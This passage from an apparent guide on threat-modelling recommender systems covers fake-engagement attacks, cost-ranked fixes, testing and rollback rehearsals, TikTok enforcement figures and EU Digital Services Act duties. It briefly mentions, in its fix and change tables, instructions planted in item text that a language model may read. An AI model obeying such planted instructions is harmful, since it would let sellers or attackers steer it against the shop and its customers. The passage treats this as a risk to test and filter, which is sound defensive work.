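FRAME covers attacks on learning, so it has no entry for a checkpoint that runs code when loaded. A marketplace that relied on FRAME alone would miss the threat with the highest expected loss in the example. The marketplace could still use FRAME's questionnaire, which has sensible questions about who can change the training data and what the outputs reveal. It should replace the published success rates with results from its own tests where it can.

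### Harms to people

The loss column in the worked example counts what the marketplace loses, but much of the harm from attacks on recommenders falls on other people. When fake clicks push an honest seller's kettle out of a row, the seller loses her income, but the marketplace may lose almost nothing because it still earns its commission on the kettle that replaces hers.

The gap is wider for privacy. Suppose a leak lets outsiders work out that 12 customers are pregnant, and the marketplace expects to pay each of them $500 in compensation. With one attempt a year and a success rate of 0.5, the expected annual loss is $3,000, far below the loss from any threat in the table. If the customers' employers learn of the pregnancies and the customers never find out how, the marketplace pays nothing, even though one of them may have lost her job. Microsoft's labels work better here, because Microsoft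 rates inferring a sensitive attribute from confidential data as Important regardless of how much the company loses.

Coordinated blocking raises the same problem in politics. The $10,000 in the example might cover a moderator's time and some lost advertising. But if the target is a candidate in the last week before an election, no later payment can restore the audience she lost.

Assigning a larger sum to each of these harms would make the ranking depend on a number that nobody can defend. It seems more honest to record separately who would be harmed, how many people, how badly, and whether they could recover. A team can then set a rule, such as always dealing with a threat that could do serious and lasting harm to someone who can't protect themselves, whatever the expected loss.

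Applying such a rule takes some discipline, because people who want a threat fixed can almost always describe it as serious. It helps if someone outside the engineering team applies the rule, perhaps the person who answers complaints from customers and sellers.

### From a ranking of threats to an order of fixes

Some fixes are much cheaper than others, so the largest risk isn't always the best one to fix first. The next table lists the marketplace's expected losses and adds one fix per threat, with its annual cost and the attack's success rate after the fix. These figures are also invented.

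| Fix | Cost per year | Success rate | Loss avoided per year | Avoided per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe file formats for checkpoints | $20,000 | 0.25 → 0.05 | $320,000 | $16.00 |
| Second approval for changes by staff | $15,000 | 0.5 → 0.2 | $90,000 | $6.00 |
| Filter for instructions in item text | $10,000 | 0.1 → 0.02 | $38,400 | $3.84 |
| Less weight for blocks from linked accounts | $30,000 | 0.3 → 0.1 | $80,000 | $2.67 |
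| Less weight for clicks from new accounts | $120,000 | 0.25 → 0.15 | $120,000 | $1.00 |
| Training that resists optimised profiles | $100,000 | 0.2 → 0.1 | $10,000 | $0.10 |

Bought engagement is the second-largest risk, but its fix ranks fifth because it makes recommendations worse for honest newcomers, and the resulting lost sales count towards its cost. The filter for item text addresses a much smaller risk but ranks third because it is cheap. The last fix costs ten times what it saves, so the marketplace should accept the risk it addresses for now and reconsider if the attacks become more common.

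Some fixes help with more than one threat. If new accounts count for less in all training data, the success rate of coordinated blocking might also fall from 0.3 to 0.2, and that of optimised profiles from 0.2 to 0.15. The fix would then avoid $165,000 in losses a year and clearly pay for itself. The separate fix for blocking would then prevent less loss, so the team should recalculate the table after each decision.

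Considering costs can also settle a decision when an estimate is uncertain. If checkpoint attempts happen only 0.05 times a year, safe file formats avoid $80,000 in losses a year, or $4 per dollar spent, and drop from first place to second, but the marketplace would still want them early.

The team can also work out how rare the attack would have to be for the fix to cost more than it saves. Each attempt costs the marketplace an average of $2 million without the safe format and $400,000 with it, so the fix saves $1.6 million per attempt. At $20,000 a year, it pays for itself if there is at least one attempt every 80 years on average. Nobody on the team knows whether to expect an attempt every five years or every 20, but they can probably agree that attempts are more frequent than one every 80 years.

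## How is a threat model tested and kept up to date?

Many of the numbers used to rank threats are guesses, and the list of threats may have gaps. A team can check both by attacking a copy of its model, attacking the live service with its own accounts, rehearsing a recovery, and comparing old threat lists with what happened later.

### Retraining on a log with known fakes

The team adds fake profiles it has made to a few months of the interaction log, then trains the recommender once with the fakes and once without. Because the team knows which records are false, it can measure how far the target item rises and how many of the fakes its detector finds.

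Mao and colleagues ran a test of this kind with a handful of fake accounts. Differences between runs made their film results less clear, so the tea shop should train each version several times and compare the averages.

The result depends heavily on which fake accounts the team adds. Yang and colleagues list three criteria for a practical attack: the attacker knows little about the system, the fake profiles work on models the attacker hasn't seen, and the profiles resemble those of real customers. Yang and colleagues also say that profiles made only of ratings don't suit recommenders that also learn from written reviews. The shop could therefore ask someone who has never seen the model to build the profiles from public pages. It should also test two hundred accounts that simply click on a kettle, because a seller is more likely to try that.

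This test can't show how hard it is to get fakes into the log, because the team put them there. It also leaves out the feedback loop, because a stored log has no record of any clicks real customers would have made on the promoted kettle. The "clean" log may also already contain fakes that nobody has found.

### Test accounts on the live service

NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga regularly buys fake engagement on real platforms as an experiment. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest round, from September to November 2025. The team opened 28 accounts on seven platforms, published 126 posts, and bought likes, comments, shares, views and followers. They put the cost at €252, though the same figure appears in their summary for a separate test with adverts. They traced the engagement to 30,011 fake accounts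 and checked what was left after four or five weeks.

| Platform | Fake accounts removed | Fake engagement still there |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% |

(The two TikTok figures come from a table and the main text, which disagree.)

The share of bot accounts a platform removed doesn't closely match the share of their engagement it removed. VKontakte, a Russian social network, removed nearly all the accounts but left their engagement active. Bluesky removed more than half of the accounts and none of the engagement. If a recommender still counts the likes from deleted accounts, deleting those accounts does little to protect it.

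About 76.5% of the engagement arrived within 72 hours, compared with 96% in 2024. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues interpret slower delivery as a sign of better defences. It could also mean that vendors have learned to deliver slowly to avoid detection.

When the team showed TikTok a sample of the posts, TikTok removed the fake activity from those posts but not from the others. An operator that runs its own test should therefore keep it secret from the staff who look for fakes, or it will learn how well they respond to a tip rather than how well they find fakes on their own.

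The researchers could see which likes survived, but not whether they brought the posts more real viewers. An operator can check this in its own logs. The tea shop could list twenty pairs of similar dummy products, buy clicks for one product in each pair, and compare how often real customers are shown the two. The test fills a few places in customers' rows with products they can't buy, so the shop should stop it after a few thousand showings. The shop should also keep the bought clicks out of the live model's training data, but it can train a separate copy of the model on them to see what effect they would have had.

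### Rehearsing a rollback

For this test, the shop sets up a copy of its recommender away from the live service. One engineer adds false sessions to the copy's log, starting on a date only she knows, and trains a second copy without them. She then tells her colleagues that a kettle has risen suspiciously in the recommendations, and times how long they take to find the false records, restore a checkpoint from before the attack, clean the log, retrain the model, and rebuild the search index.

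At the end, she compares the repaired model with the twin to see how much of the kettle's rise is left, and checks the log to count the genuine clicks her colleagues deleted by mistake. They will probably run into mundane problems. For example, the oldest checkpoint may be only two weeks old, or it may not load with the current preprocessing code.

The rehearsal doesn't test whether they would have noticed the attack, since she told them about it. It also leaves out real customers, who might keep clicking on the kettle after the fakes are gone.

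Companies don't seem to publish rehearsals like this. The nearest public example is a stress test that ANCOM, Romania's digital regulator, held with platforms, authorities and civil society groups in March 2025, before the rerun of the presidential election. The European Commission said in a reply quoted by Romania Insider that the test let platforms "test their level of preparedness", but it gave no results. The exercise was about preparing for an election, and the reply doesn't suggest that anyone practised restoring a model.

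### Comparing incidents with the old list

After a real incident, someone should look for it in the threat model as it stood beforehand. If it wasn't there, the team probably used the wrong method or involved the wrong people. If it was ranked near the bottom, the estimates were wrong. If it was ranked near the top and the team had already dealt with it, the defence failed.

According to Albert, TikTok's 2023 risk assessment made election misinformation a "Tier 1" priority a year before the Romanian election. The company had therefore identified the general threat, and any failure was in its defences. But "election misinformation" is so broad that it would match almost anything that went wrong in an election. An entry is easier to test if it names an attacker, a route and a rough size, such as "a vendor uses thousands of accounts to post comments for one candidate".

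The imaginary marketplace can also check its estimates for common threats against actual counts. It expected 400 attempts a year to buy engagement. If its fraud team counts 900 next year, the estimate was too low and the ranking of threats may change. For rare threats, the marketplace can check whether its list would have included incidents at other companies, such as the coordinated blocking on Twitter or the intern at ByteDance. Neither check accounts for attacks that nobody noticed.

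### What counts of removed accounts leave out

TikTok publishes more about fake activity than most platforms, and Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues rate its reports as the most transparent of the seven. 1news.az's *TikTok removed about 600,000 videos in Azerbaijan* gives its latest worldwide figures, for April to June 2026. In those months TikTok stopped the creation of more than 352 million fake accounts, removed 6.2 billion fake likes and 2.7 billion fake followers, and blocked 7.5 billion attempts to inflate follower counts.

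It is hard to tell from the number of fake accounts a platform removes whether its protection is improving. TikTok removed 118.6 million in the third quarter of 2025 (Lanka Business Online, *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*) and 147.7 million in the fourth (Arab News, *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA*, 2026). The number then fell by 42% to 86.3 million in the first quarter of 2026 (ARY News, *TikTok Releases Q1 2026 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, 2026). The fall could mean that there were fewer fake accounts, that TikTok stopped more of them at sign-up, or that it missed more.

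A count also gives every account equal weight, however many followers it has. TikTok removed 26.3 million fake accounts in the EU in the second half of 2025, according to its *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for that period. Finland and Italy had about 2.1 million each, but the Finnish accounts had 0.3 million followers in total and the Italian ones had 5.2 million.

The difference is much larger for influence operations. The same report lists six networks with a total of 560 accounts and about a million followers. That is an average of nearly 1,800 followers per account, compared with about three for the 26.3 million ordinary fake accounts. Removing all 560 accounts would hardly change the headline figure.

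SecurityLab's *Миллион забаненных ботов в день, а толку ноль* (2026), an article on a Russian security news site, makes a similar criticism. Its example is six accounts run from Kazakhstan that had nearly 493,000 followers. TikTok's reports don't show how many people saw a network's posts before TikTok removed the network, how long it went unnoticed, or how far its material spread. SecurityLab concludes that the totals mostly measure how much work the moderators did.

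TikTok's EU report has these gaps. For fake likes and followers, the column for engagement before TikTok acted gives the number it prevented, not how much exposure the removed ones had already brought. For the influence networks, views after action are listed as "Not measured". Yet TikTok does publish views for one kind of removed content. In the same six months, it removed 170,680 videos in the EU for breaking its rules on edited and AI-generated media, and those videos had 513 million views, about 3,000 each. A similar figure for the influence networks' videos therefore looks feasible.

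### Measures closer to harm

Suppose two shops each face an attack by 200 fake accounts that gives a kettle 1,000 extra showings a day. The figures are invented.

| | Shop A | Shop B |
|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts closed | 190 | 60 |
| Time to detection | 6 days | 1 day |
| Extra showings before detection | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| Time from detection to a clean model | 1 day | 1 day |
| Extra showings in total | 7,000 | 2,000 |
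| Honest customers wrongly restricted | 100 | 300 |

Shop A closes three times as many accounts as Shop B, but the kettle gains more than three times as much exposure there. Shop B leaves 140 of the fake accounts open but excludes their clicks from the training data. It also acts on only one day's evidence, so it restricts more honest people. Whether the lower exposure justifies this depends on how the restriction affects them.

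*Exposure gained before detection* is how many more times the item was shown than it would otherwise have been. The shop has to estimate this, for example from similar kettles that nobody promoted.

*Time to detection* is measured from the first fake click. In a real attack, the shop learns when that click happened only afterwards, and the average leaves out attacks the shop never finds. A shop that misses every difficult attack could therefore have a short average detection time. It is better to calculate this measure separately for attacks the shop has planted itself, because it knows when they started and can count the ones it missed.

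*Time to a clean model* runs until the live model ranks items roughly as it would have without the false records, even if the accounts are closed earlier.

*Honest users wrongly restricted* is the hardest to measure. allAfrica's *TikTok Removes Over 750,000 Videos for Platform Violations in Kenya* reports that TikTok removed 188.3 million videos worldwide in the second quarter of 2026 and restored about 6.3 million after appeals, or 3.3% of removals. The true share of mistakes may be higher, because some people don't appeal. A customer can't appeal if the shop gives her clicks less weight without telling her. The shop should check a random sample of restricted accounts by hand and report the results for newcomers separately.

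### Changes that should reopen the model

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new signal in the score | Estimates of what manipulation costs and gains | The live test, with the new signal |
| Faster retraining | The time a detector has before false clicks reach the model | The rollback rehearsal |
| A language model that reads item text | The assumption that a description can't give instructions | Tests with planted text |
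| A new supplier | Checks on files and data feeds | Loading tests, with a record of what came from where |
| Published code or weights | The assumption that attackers have to guess | The offline test, with profiles built on the published model |

The engineer who changes a score weight may not know that a threat model exists, so the checklist for each release should include questions about the threat model. The team should also set a date for a full review, because some changes happen outside the company. For example, fake accounts may get cheaper.

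A change that reduces one harm can also make an attack easier. Ora de Sibiu reports that the Commission, in its preliminary findings of November 2026, suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal and give more weight to preferences that users state explicitly. This might help people who get stuck in a stream of upsetting videos. But it could also give each press of "Not interested" more influence over recommendations, and a rival could pay for thousands of presses.

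### The legal duty on very large platforms

The tea shop can choose whether to have a threat model, but the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires something similar from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. As of 2025, 23 platforms and two search engines needed a yearly outside audit, according to KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* (2026).

Article 34 requires these companies to assess "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, fundamental rights or minors, and to consider how the design of their recommenders affects those risks. The assessment must also cover "intentional manipulation of their service, including by inauthentic use", as worded in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*. Article 35 then requires the companies to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find.

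| | Security team's threat model | Assessment under Article 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Harm to assets | Harm to society |
| Cause | Somebody attacks | An attack, the design itself, or ordinary use |
| Typical entry | A vendor's accounts push an item past retrieval | Manipulation affects an election |
| Timing | When the system changes | Every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact |
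| Readers | Engineers and managers | Regulators, auditors and, in a published version, the public |

The two can support each other. A security team can supply the numbers an assessment needs, such as how much exposure bought comments gain. The legal duty covers harms that an operator might otherwise leave out because they don't cost it money.

The published documents contain little evidence about recommender manipulation so far. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, publishes a yearly overview. Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, which discusses the first overview, notes that platforms reported more covert behaviour, especially during national elections. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises that overview as largely a descriptive compilation. In the second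 overview (European Board for Digital Services, 2026), the Board names recommenders built to maximise engagement as a risk factor for minors. It declines to call any company's measures good practice and states that the overview doesn't evaluate compliance.

Two civil society groups, Liberties and EPD, compared the companies' own first set of reports with the second, from November 2025. Their paper *From First to Second Iteration* finds no substantive progress in how companies deal with risks to public debate and elections. In an earlier paper on the first set, the groups complained about a lack of data on whether the measures work. TikTok's removal figures have much the same gap.

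According to Albert, TikTok's auditor, KPMG, said it lacked the information to form an opinion on how the company managed risks in its 2024 assessment. KPMG said it couldn't finish the audit without documents explaining the basis for the European Commission's open proceedings.

The Commission's inquiry into TikTok and the Romanian election may eventually produce better evidence. SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024) explains that the Commission can carry out inspections and request access to algorithms.

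The European Commission has moved faster on harm that involves no attacker. In February 2026 it provisionally found that TikTok hadn't adequately assessed how features such as infinite scroll and its recommender could harm users (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). In its November findings, the Commission made a similar complaint about the "For You" feed and suggested that TikTok test its algorithm regularly. TikTok disputes the November findings and says they misrepresent how its platform works.
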